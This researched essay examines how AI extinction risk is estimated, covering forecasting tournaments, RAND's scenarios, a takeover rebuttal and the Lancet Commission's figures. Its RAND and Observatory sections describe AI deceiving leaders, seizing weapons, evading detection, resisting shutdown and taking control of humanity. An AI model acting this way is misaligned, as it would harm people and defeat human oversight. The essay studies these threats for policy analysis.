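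It isn't clear which answers are better. Percentages may pull people towards numbers between 1 and 100, while "1 in X" and the rare examples may pull them towards lottery odds. When the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been copying it or may have meant that the risk was negligible. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and might be harder to influence, but Karger had not yet tried the experiment on them.

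Comparisons can also raise an estimate. In her interview with Karger, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as roughly correct. This is only one guess, but Karger's team is testing the method on many such events, whose true frequencies are known, to find out how best to ask about small probabilities.

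Small probabilities are hard to estimate partly because everyday experience gives people little practice with them and few bounds on a guess. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is between ten thousand and a billion, but has no comparable bounds for the probability of extinction. People may also answer "5%" to avoid sounding overconfident. Titotal imagines a man who gives this answer when estimating the chance of a caldera-forming eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next fifty years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

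The choice of who took part also affects the results. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that treats extinction as one of its main concerns, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the risks were not serious. The published figures might therefore understate experts' worry and overstate that of superforecasters.

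General attitudes also affect the estimates, since participants who gave a high risk for one cause tended to give high risks for the others. These participants may be pessimistic in general, or they may believe that society is fragile or that AI will make nuclear and biological dangers worse.

Definitions are the easiest problem to fix. The institute reviewed earlier work and found that "risk from AI" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. It then spent about six months writing precise questions, some with several pages of definitions. This made the disagreement between superforecasters and experts easier to interpret but did not remove it. Fodor and Ord also estimated the same outcome over the same period, so definitions cannot explain the 20,000-fold difference between their estimates.

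Titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative, and other critics argue that such numbers should not guide policy at all. Karger would still use them to test whether a conclusion depends on whose estimates are used. Anyone who puts the tournament's figures into another calculation, as the Lancet Commission later did, can run it with the superforecasters' estimates and again with the experts'. When Matt Clancy did this in a study of the costs and benefits of scientific research, his results differed greatly between the two sets of estimates.

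## RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone

Some of the tournament's forecasters doubted that an AI could kill every scattered group of people on Earth. In 2025, a year after assessing catastrophic risks for Congress, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether one could. They gave no probability. Forecasts often put the risk of extinction from AI at 0 to 10% by 2100, but Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the three doubted such forecasts were much use to policymakers.

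### A hypothesis to refute

The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. One convincing counterexample would have refuted it.

The RAND researchers made the test hard to meet. Only the death of every human being counted, so a scenario that ended in the collapse of civilisation would not refute their hypothesis. A scenario that might end in extinction would not refute it either, because the hypothesis included the word "conclusively". The researchers asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and did not consider whether it would try.

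This approach is useful because it forces analysts to describe specific scenarios, which readers can check one step at a time even if they can't judge how likely the whole scenario is. People who worry about AI often find it difficult to be this specific. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026 because he thought the industry was acting irresponsibly. He then wrote that it was very hard to convey specific scenarios of how AI would end humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

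### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The team chose three means of killing people: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate). For nuclear weapons, the team considered three ways AI might cause a launch, listed in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might give AI a role in its decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team judged that existing safeguards rule out AI-caused nuclear use, but that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or an AI broke into the systems.

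The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all usable farmland, and burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is weak evidence, because a smaller disaster could still kill every human. Famine models are better evidence, since up to 3 billion people survive even the largest war they simulate.

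The RAND team took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people, a pandemic would have to spare no more than one person in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost that lethal and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw the threat, because an attacker would have to find and kill them separately. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but could not rule them out.

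The geoengineering scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because survivors could move to cooler regions, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The difficulty would be making that much without international monitors noticing.

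Vermeer and colleagues called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They did not treat the hypothesis as refuted, because it was unclear what AI would contribute. The danger comes from the gases, which people could make without AI. An AI would matter if it could organise their production or concealment better than people could, but the team did not establish that it could.

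The three means could also work together. A less lethal pandemic might be enough if nuclear attacks then hit the places where people survived, and a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This makes Vermeer's few thousand survivors less reassuring, since they might be enough to restart the species in good conditions, but conditions after such an attack would be very bad.

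### Four capabilities to watch for

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction by these means:

- It has the objective of causing human extinction.
- It can control key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection.
- It can survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

If any of the four requirements were missing, the attempt would fail, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate. They can therefore serve as indicators to monitor. An AI that could deceive people but depended on them for electricity would be dangerous, but it could not kill everyone.

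Progress on the four capabilities has been uneven. Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers had already observed AI with some capacity for scheming and deception. Control of physical systems depends partly on robots, and the team thought that an AI acting without human helpers would need capable general-purpose robots to be common. Another RAND paper warns that a software update might be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, although it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. The fourth capability seems the furthest away, because data centres need power stations, spare parts and the people who supply them.

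The 2026 International AI Safety Report used a similar list to judge whether AI could escape human control, a less extreme outcome than extinction. According to the summary in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems cannot do this and would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. This list does not include the objective of killing everyone or the ability to function without people. Moon has since contributed to *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which derives three indicators from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems.

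The first capability is the most disputed. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* starts from the opposite view, that poorly specified goals, careless organisations or human misuse could all lead to catastrophe without the AI being hostile. The two positions are compatible if RAND's claim covers only its own three scenarios. Someone would have to make the gases in secret and on a vast scale, and it is hard to see how that could be a side effect. Other routes to extinction may not require intent. Some of the tournament's forecasters, for example, imagined an AI removing oxygen from the air to protect its machinery.

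The objective could also come from people. A group that wanted to end humanity could direct an AI toward that goal and maintain it until near the end, so the AI would not need the fourth capability until then. The pathogen scenario already involves people who oversee and carry out the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Why there might be time to respond

Vermeer and colleagues expected extinction to take long enough for people to respond. In each scenario, the first attack leaves survivors whom the attacker must then reach. Making hundreds of megatons of gas would also take time. As people died, the infrastructure that keeps AI running would almost certainly shut down.

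A simple calculation shows how much protection dispersal gives. Suppose survivors live in 1,000 isolated communities and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx0.004\%,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker who almost always succeeds against a single community would therefore almost certainly fail against all of them, if it had only one attempt at each.

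Time helps only if people notice the danger early enough to act. The third capability is avoiding detection, so an AI that met all four conditions might give little warning. The gases would be especially hard to deal with once released, because they would heat the planet for centuries. If a pandemic were the first sign of an attack, people would be trying to save the remaining survivors.

Vermeer nevertheless argues against stopping AI development as a precaution. He writes that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers. He also supports AI safety research because the same work would prevent smaller and more certain harms.

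### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such dangers, replied a month after the report came out with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The reply argues that RAND's team examined the wrong step, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after about 1,150 deaths in a population of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000.

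An AI that took control of humanity in this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could order one group to kill another, or have people build weapons under a false pretext. In the discussion below the post, its author adds that there would be "no hurry", since humanity would probably never regain control.

The calculation about isolated communities shows that repeated attempts remove most of the protection that dispersal gave, if an attacker can return to each community and the survivors cannot escape or defend themselves in the meantime. Each attempt in the table still has a 99% chance of success.

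| Attempts on each community | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 0.004% |
| Two | 99% | 90% |
| Three | 99.99% | 99.9% |

An AI that took control first would also not need all four of RAND's capabilities at the start. It would still have to influence physical systems and people, but it could make people maintain its power stations until it had built machines to do the work. It might acquire the objective of killing everyone much later or never. Anyone who waited for all four capabilities to appear before acting could therefore be too late.

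RAND's team could reply that Rotterdam is a poor measure of how easily a population submits, because a large army was invading when the city was bombed, and Allied forces ended the occupation five years later. It could add that an AI would start without an army, even though humanity would have no outside ally against it. Someone would still have to explain how the AI took control, and the Observatory offers only a sketch in which the AI manipulates the media, shapes people's beliefs and hires helpers with stolen money. The Observatory concedes that this is speculative and that calculation could do little to confirm or refute it.

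The team could also say that the objection changes the question, as one commenter on the Observatory's post did. The commenter argued that RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods of killing everyone and that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. An AI in control of humanity would have the power to cause extinction but might have no reason to use it.

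This defence works for the report's narrow hypothesis, but not for the argument against precaution that Vermeer bases on it. If an AI gaining control is the decisive step, people would need to respond before that happens, and the survival of scattered communities afterwards would be little comfort. Carlsmith also treats a permanent loss of control as almost certainly an existential catastrophe, even if people survive.

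Researchers at RAND have long disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. At an earlier panel described in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*, two thought AI did not currently pose an irreversible threat, and one pointed to humanity's long record of resilience. Two others, including Benjamin Boudreaux, thought AI did threaten humanity's future and noted that it could do so without causing extinction.

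*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise about loss of control that Vermeer and Boudreaux worked on together. Participants had to advise the US President after a cyberattack. A week into the scenario, RAND's organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. The participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also treats loss of control as an emergency that governments should prepare for in its own right.

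### What an unsuccessful search can show

How much the team's failure to find a conclusive scenario should reassure anyone depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a workable route to extinction exists, and $d$ the probability that the analysts would find it if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that a route exists is

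$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has a real route to killing everyone, and an 80% chance that the analysts would find such a route if it existed. After the analysts find none, that person should lower the 50% to 17%. If the analysts had only a 20% chance of finding a route, the figure should fall to 44%.

There are reasons to think $d$ was low. Three people examined three means of extinction, all familiar from earlier work on existential risk. The Observatory objects that they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, and gave no reason why it would use only those three. A team that found a workable route might also decide not to publish it, so published scenarios would probably be rare even if workable routes exist.

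The result is more informative about the means the team did examine, because some of the limits are physical. Greater intelligence would not increase the number of existing warheads or the soot they could produce. An AI might have more weapons built, but that would take time and factories and give people another chance to notice. There is no comparable limit on how persuasive an AI might become, so the analysis is much less reassuring about a scenario that depends on people choosing to help.

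## The Lancet Commission's estimate in lost years of healthy life

RAND's researchers declined to put a probability on extinction from AI. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health used probabilities that others had produced, and expressed the danger in lost years of healthy life, the unit health researchers use to compare diseases. This let its 35 members list AI and nuclear war alongside smoking and obesity. They presented the results on 11 October 2026 at the World Health Summit in Berlin.

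A Lancet commission is a panel that the medical journal *The Lancet* sets up to study a large problem and recommend what to do. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, chaired this one. In IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), a transcript of his first announcement, Murray said he hoped to publish the results at the end of 2024. The threats he named included pandemics, climate change, conflict and obesity, but not AI or nuclear weapons. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a later podcast note from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the report was expected in February at the Munich Security Conference and described malicious AI as a "wildcard".

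### From hundreds of threats to seventeen

The Commission reviewed hundreds of possible threats. To make the main list, a threat had to account for at least a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) between 2025 and 2100. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, so the total for any cause is

$$\text{DALYs}=\text{years lost to early death}+(\text{years lived in ill health}\times\text{severity}).$$

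Dying 40 years early adds 40 DALYs, and living for 20 years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health adds 4. Covid-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs, so two such pandemics would roughly reach the threshold.

The threat also had to be one that governments could reduce and that the researchers had enough information to estimate. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the Commission excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they were too unlikely and there was too little scope for intervention. Dockrill explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) that it left out mirror bacteria because nobody has made one yet and it thought it was too early to quantify the danger.

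Infobae reports that the Commission also excluded ischaemic heart disease and several cancers because they already receive a lot of attention and money. That reason seems harder to apply consistently, since the list includes smoking and high blood pressure, which are major causes of heart disease and have been targets of health policy for decades.

Reports disagree about what the billion DALYs measure. Dockrill describes them as potentially avoidable losses, while El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* applies the threshold to the total loss that the Commission expects if current trends continue. Kanem's remarks at the launch support the second reading, since she described each major threat as reaching a billion DALYs in the reference scenario. A threat therefore qualified because of its total burden, although most news reports quote avoidable losses for each threat.

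The Commission arranged the threats in a pyramid. The top tier contains the two threats that the Commission thinks could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious use of AI. Kanem called the risk of extinction this century "non-zero". The second tier contains fifteen "major catastrophic threats", and below them are 99 other diseases and risks that each account for more than 500 million DALYs, according to El Espectador.

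"Malicious use" describes only part of what the Commission put under AI. The category includes people using AI to create pathogens, but Infobae also lists cascading failures in hospitals and other essential services that come to depend on AI. Common Dreams quotes a passage on loss of control, in which AI systems develop goals of their own that lead them to disempower or eliminate humanity. Nobody in that scenario needs to intend harm, so it is much closer to Carlsmith's argument than to terrorism.

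The Commission includes war between states, accidental explosions, terrorism and the use of AI in nuclear systems in the nuclear threat, and considers international crises the greatest danger. It counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, whereas Alfano's catalogue contains eight close calls over a slightly longer period. If each close call had a 10% chance of escalating, the probability that all would end safely would be 43% for eight close calls and 11% for 21. The longer list is therefore stronger evidence against a high chance of escalation, unless the added incidents were minor ones that were unlikely to lead to war.

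Nuclear war's place in the top tier is open to dispute. RAND's team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone, and in the famine models up to 3 billion people survive even the worst war. The term "extinction potential" is compatible with both findings because it means only that extinction could follow, perhaps through a second disaster, not that it is likely.

### Avoidable years

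The projections build on the Global Burden of Disease study, in which Murray's institute estimates how much death and ill health each cause produces. They cover 204 countries and territories and differ by age and sex. The reference scenario is the future the institute's models project as most likely if current trends continue. According to Dockrill, it includes 246 billion DALYs from all diseases and injuries between 2025 and 2100, or about 3.3 billion a year.

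For each threat, the Commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one. The avoidable loss, which it calls "amenable", is the difference:

$$A=D_{\text{worst}}-D_{\text{best}}.$$

A threat that causes 30 billion DALYs in the worst future and 20 billion in the best has an avoidable loss of 10 billion. So does a threat that causes 11 billion in the worst future and 1 billion in the best, although the first threat does far more damage in either future. The avoidable loss can also exceed what action would save compared with current trends, because the worst future may be worse than the one those trends would lead to.

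Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The obesity figure includes poor diet and lack of exercise. The climate figure compares about 1.8 °C of warming with 4.4 °C. It covers effects such as extreme heat and air pollution but leaves out displacement, drought and harm to mental health, so the true loss is probably larger.

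All the figures in the table are avoidable losses. The organisers' own description, World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, defines the measure as "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, meaning the difference between the best and worst scenarios. Some news reports instead describe the figures as the total healthy years that could be lost to each threat. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* presents 10.4 billion as the healthy years that could be lost to malicious AI, and calls this about the same as the loss from obesity, although the obesity figure is more than twice as large. Infobae likewise writes of up to 23.1 billion years lost to obesity.

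The figures for the two extinction threats are also expected values. Europa Press explains that they take account of both impact and likelihood. The nuclear estimate also includes 133 million avoidable deaths. This is an average across possible futures, including the many in which no nuclear war happens, and not the death toll of a war. A war that killed 5 billion people would produce that average if its probability were about 2.7%, as would a war that killed 2 billion if its probability were about 6.7%.

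Dividing 9.35 billion DALYs by 133 million deaths gives about 70 DALYs per death. That is more than most people alive today could expect to lose by dying early, but the Commission also considered war survivors' lasting injuries and illnesses.

### Probabilities from 2022

The institute could estimate obesity from decades of health records, but there has never been a global AI disaster, so the Commission relied on forecasts from specialists and superforecasters. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the Commission's probabilities of extinction by 2100 to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave 0.38% (rounded to 0.4% in the Commission's report) and AI specialists gave 3%. The Commission noted a "wide divergence" between forecasters.

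A simple illustration shows how such probabilities translate into DALYs. It is not the Commission's own method. Suppose extinction killed 8.3 billion people, roughly the present world population, and each lost an average of 40 healthy years. The total loss would be

$$8.3\times10^9\times40\approx3.3\times10^{11},$$

or about 330 billion DALYs. That is as much as a century of ordinary disease and injury at the average rate in the reference scenario. Multiplying it by the probability of extinction gives the expected loss.

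| Probability of extinction | Expected DALYs |
|---|---|
| 0.4%, superforecasters | 1.3 billion |
| 3%, AI specialists | 10 billion |
| 7%, enough to match the obesity figure | 23 billion |
| 10% | 33 billion |

The specialists' result is very close to the Commission's 10.4 billion, but the match is weak evidence that the Commission relied on their estimate. If each person lost 70 years instead of 40, the specialists' probability would give 17 billion DALYs and the superforecasters' would give 2.3 billion. The Commission's figure would then correspond to a probability of about 1.8%, between the two groups' estimates. The Commission's figure may also include disasters that leave survivors.

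Still, the superforecasters' estimate alone can hardly explain the figure. With a 0.4% chance of extinction, an expected loss of 10.4 billion DALYs would require everyone alive today to lose more than 300 years if extinction occurred. Either the Commission gave considerable weight to the specialists' view, or much of the loss comes from AI disasters short of extinction.

The calculation also treats the whole expected loss as avoidable, which would be correct only if the best future had no risk. Suppose that good policy could at best cut the specialists' 3% to 1%. The avoidable loss would then be 2% of 330 billion, or 6.6 billion DALYs. Estimating the avoidable loss therefore requires a judgment about how much of the danger policy can remove, which forecasters were not asked for in the tournament's headline question about extinction. Using the superforecasters' 0.4% as the best future and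 the specialists' 3% as the worst would be a mistake, because the resulting gap of 8.6 billion DALYs would measure how much the two groups disagree, not what governments could prevent.

By the same arithmetic, extinction appears to account for only a small part of the nuclear figure. Nuclear specialists in the tournament put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.5%, which gives about 1.7 billion DALYs, and the superforecasters' 0.074% gives about 0.25 billion. Unless the true chance of extinction is much higher, most of the Commission's 9.35 billion must come from wars that many people survive, even though the Commission put nuclear war in the top tier because it could end humanity.

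The AI probabilities were four years old when the Commission published them. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups of forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Faster progress does not necessarily make extinction more likely, but in the follow-up survey the AI specialists raised their median to 6% on the assumption that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. At 6%, the illustrative calculation gives about 20 billion DALYs, almost as many as for obesity.

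Anderson contrasts the specialists' 3%, which dates from 2022, with a more recent estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That would give at least 33 billion DALYs, well above the obesity figure. One employee's estimate is no better tested than a panel's median, but replacing this one probability could move AI from fourth place to first among the Commission's figures.

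### What a common unit compares and what it hides

Health ministries already use DALYs to decide between spending on vaccines and spending on hospitals. Using the same unit for AI and nuclear war lets them judge whether a rare disaster deserves as much attention as a common illness. DALYs also count injury and disability, which a comparison of deaths would miss. For the two top threats, a small chance of an enormous loss can equal the expected loss from widespread ill health. Anyone arguing that AI is a distraction from ordinary health problems would need to explain why the estimated probability of an AI disaster is much too high or why expected loss is the wrong measure.

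A single column of figures does not show how good the evidence for each one is. The institute can check its obesity forecasts against new health records every few years, but nobody can check the AI estimate this way, and the two probabilities behind it differ by a factor of eight. El Espectador reports that the Commission did not estimate the extinction threats with the same kind of statistical model as obesity or chronic disease, and that it acknowledged much greater uncertainty. The Commission also warned that these threats deserve special attention even where their central estimates are lower than those of others. Printing 10.4 billion to three significant figures makes that warning easier to miss.

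Dockrill notes that the Commission calculated each threat separately, so adding the figures together would count some losses twice. For instance, obesity raises blood pressure, and both are on the list. The two extinction threats also overlap, because the Commission mentions AI-controlled nuclear weapons under both. The list includes natural pandemics and pathogens made with the help of AI, but it has no separate entry for pathogens engineered without AI.

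For extinction, the largest omission is everyone who would have lived later, because DALYs measure only the health lost by people who are born. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted future generations and put the loss from extinction at $10^{16}$ life-years, about 30,000 times the 330 billion in the illustration. With that figure, even the superforecasters' 0.4% gives an expected loss of 40 trillion life-years, more than 1,700 times the Commission's estimate for obesity. This comparison assumes that today's obesity policies will make no difference after 2100, but they would have to keep saving lives for many thousands of years to close the gap.

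People who give little weight to lives in the distant future may prefer the Commission's approach. A health ministry is mainly responsible for people who are alive now or will be soon, and an estimate that counted lives over the next 1.6 million years would give it little reason to spend money on anything except preventing extinction. The Commission's choice keeps ordinary illness significant in the comparison, but it excludes the lost future lives that are the main reason many researchers consider extinction worse than other disasters.

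DALYs work best for comparing futures with similar numbers of people, because a smaller population has less disease. Part of the avoidable burden from low educational attainment, for example, comes from population growth, since better-educated women tend to have fewer children. By the same reasoning, an event that killed everyone in 2050 would count as preventing the following 50 years of ordinary disease, which amounts to about 164 billion DALYs in the reference scenario, or half of the loss in the illustration. A sensible analyst would not subtract this amount from the loss.

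The threshold of a billion DALYs can also exclude a hazard that might kill everyone. In the illustration, such a hazard needs a probability of about 0.3% to reach the threshold, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would not qualify on size alone. Leaving out asteroids and supervolcanoes is reasonable on this basis, because the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural hazards at 0.0043%, which gives only about 14 million DALYs. Smaller disasters with survivors would add to that total, but they would have to add hundreds of millions of DALYs to bring it near a billion.

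The Commission left out mirror bacteria. It had no historical data on them or on AI disasters, but it included AI because forecasters had supplied probabilities, which the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had not done. In practice, a new danger can enter the comparison only after someone has given a numerical estimate of it, even if that estimate is little more than an opinion. The Commission could have invented an estimate for mirror bacteria, but that might have misled readers more than leaving them out. Murray said it was too early to include mirror life, so its absence does not mean the risk is low.

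### Coverage after the launch

Much of the early coverage led with extinction, although 15 of the 17 threats would not cause it. Anderson reported the launch under the headline "Is the World Ending? A Lancet Commission Says Maybe", while panellists in Berlin described those 15 as "among the less dramatic major catastrophes". CNN linked the findings to the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned that its own models could pose a catastrophic or existential risk. CNN also said that the AI estimate was theoretical and that the obesity estimate was based on more empirical data.

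An editorial in *The Lancet* said that the Commission did not aim to rank the threats. Journalists had trouble following this because the figures are easy to rank. Infobae said that the numbers were not a ranking, but it also listed the three largest. El Espectador was more careful and noted that the high figure for obesity does not make nuclear war or AI a minor threat. It also reported that the leading threat is low educational attainment in sub-Saharan Africa and obesity in every other large region.

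Anderson looked most closely at where the extinction probabilities came from, and noted that the Commission's report does not name the forecasters, so readers cannot check what else they predicted. Common Dreams, which publishes progressive news and opinion, emphasised the Commission's call for countries to act together, since no government alone can protect its population from these dangers.

In Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*, Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist at University College London and a member of the Commission, says the exercise is meant to help policymakers see where action would do the most good, not just to present alarming scenarios. It can do this better for obesity or smoking than for AI, because researchers have measured the effects of many health policies but have no comparable evidence on how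 far any policy would reduce the risk of extinction.

The Commission asks governments to prepare health systems for the threats, invest much more in new technology, and support independent monitoring of current and emerging dangers. It also calls for stronger non-proliferation agreements and smaller nuclear arsenals. With *The Lancet*, it plans to publish a regularly updated Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health. The Monitor could update the 2022 probabilities, and could add mirror bacteria if researchers find a credible way to estimate the risk.

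## Reception in universities

The Lancet Commission took its extinction probabilities from a field that many academics distrust, including some who work in it. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted a long critique, *Democratising Risk*. Cremer and Kemp (2021) call the study of global catastrophe vital but argue that its methods are not yet good enough and might even increase the danger.

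### The values behind the definitions

They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they trace to papers that Nick Bostrom, the Oxford institute's founder, published from 2002 onwards. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in changing human beings into something more capable. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome contains the most well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermism is the view that an action's effects on the distant future can matter more than its effects on people alive now.

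Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

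Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief may be true, but they object that a minority's values can determine which risks researchers study and what they recommend. Toby Ord tried to avoid this in *The Precipice* by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. He would leave that question to a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion after humanity has made itself safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to their potential before they know what it is.

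They also consider the reply that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike. People agree much more easily about extinction than about stagnation or dystopia, so the criticism applies to some work more than other work. It largely doesn't apply to RAND's team or to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who studied the death of every human being. It does apply to Carlsmith, because his last premise is a judgement that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe even if people survived. Beard and colleagues had already discussed the problem with Baum in 2020, noting that researchers use terms like "existential catastrophe" both to describe an event and to judge it.

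### One hazard at a time

The second group of criticisms concerns how researchers rank the dangers. Ord separates risks that could directly destroy humanity's potential from "risk factors" that make such a disaster more likely. Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands society or the climate well enough to draw that line. They say the distinction favours speculation in practice, with AI ranked above climate change, for which there is far more data, because nobody has yet ruled out every story in which AI kills everyone. They warn that a field that looks for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction".

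Some researchers prefer the methods of climate science and disaster research, which treat risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The spraying might not threaten humanity by itself, but if a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped it for long enough, the warming it had held back would arrive very quickly. An analyst who asked only whether each hazard could kill everyone would miss this combined risk.

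The better question is also much harder to answer. Ten hazards form 45 possible pairs, and researchers have little data even on each hazard alone. Cremer and Kemp admit that a complex assessment is more difficult, and they do not carry one out.

They are also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values. Bostrom supposed a 1% chance that $10^{54}$ people could exist in the future. On that basis, he wrote, reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. With the inputs as Cremer and Kemp report them, the result should be

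$$10^{54}\times10^{-2}\times10^{-20}=10^{32}$$

lives, a trillion times more than Bostrom's figure. The difference has no effect on his conclusion, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the method. No evidence about the present could compete with a number that large.

### A few large donors

Cremer and Kemp list the field's funders but note that the list is incomplete. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. He also gave money to the Oxford institute and sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from a co-founder of Facebook, had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million.

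By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had also made the following grants, some of them for work that had little to do with extinction.

| Purpose | Grants by December 2021 |
|---|---|
| Potential risks from AI | $196 million |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $99 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $37 million |

AI received 59% of this money. A single donor with strong views about which danger is worst can therefore influence how many researchers study each danger, and later expert surveys will draw on those researchers. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended meetings of effective altruism, the movement most closely tied to these donors.

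This does not show that a donor bought a particular result. Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of Carlsmith's report, and some reviewers put the risk far below his 5%. It is harder to identify projects that nobody proposed because they seemed unlikely to get a grant.

### Four reforms

Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from its ethics, to state their moral and factual assumptions, and to adopt newer methods of risk assessment. Their most important request is that the field recruit people with more varied backgrounds and submit its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies.

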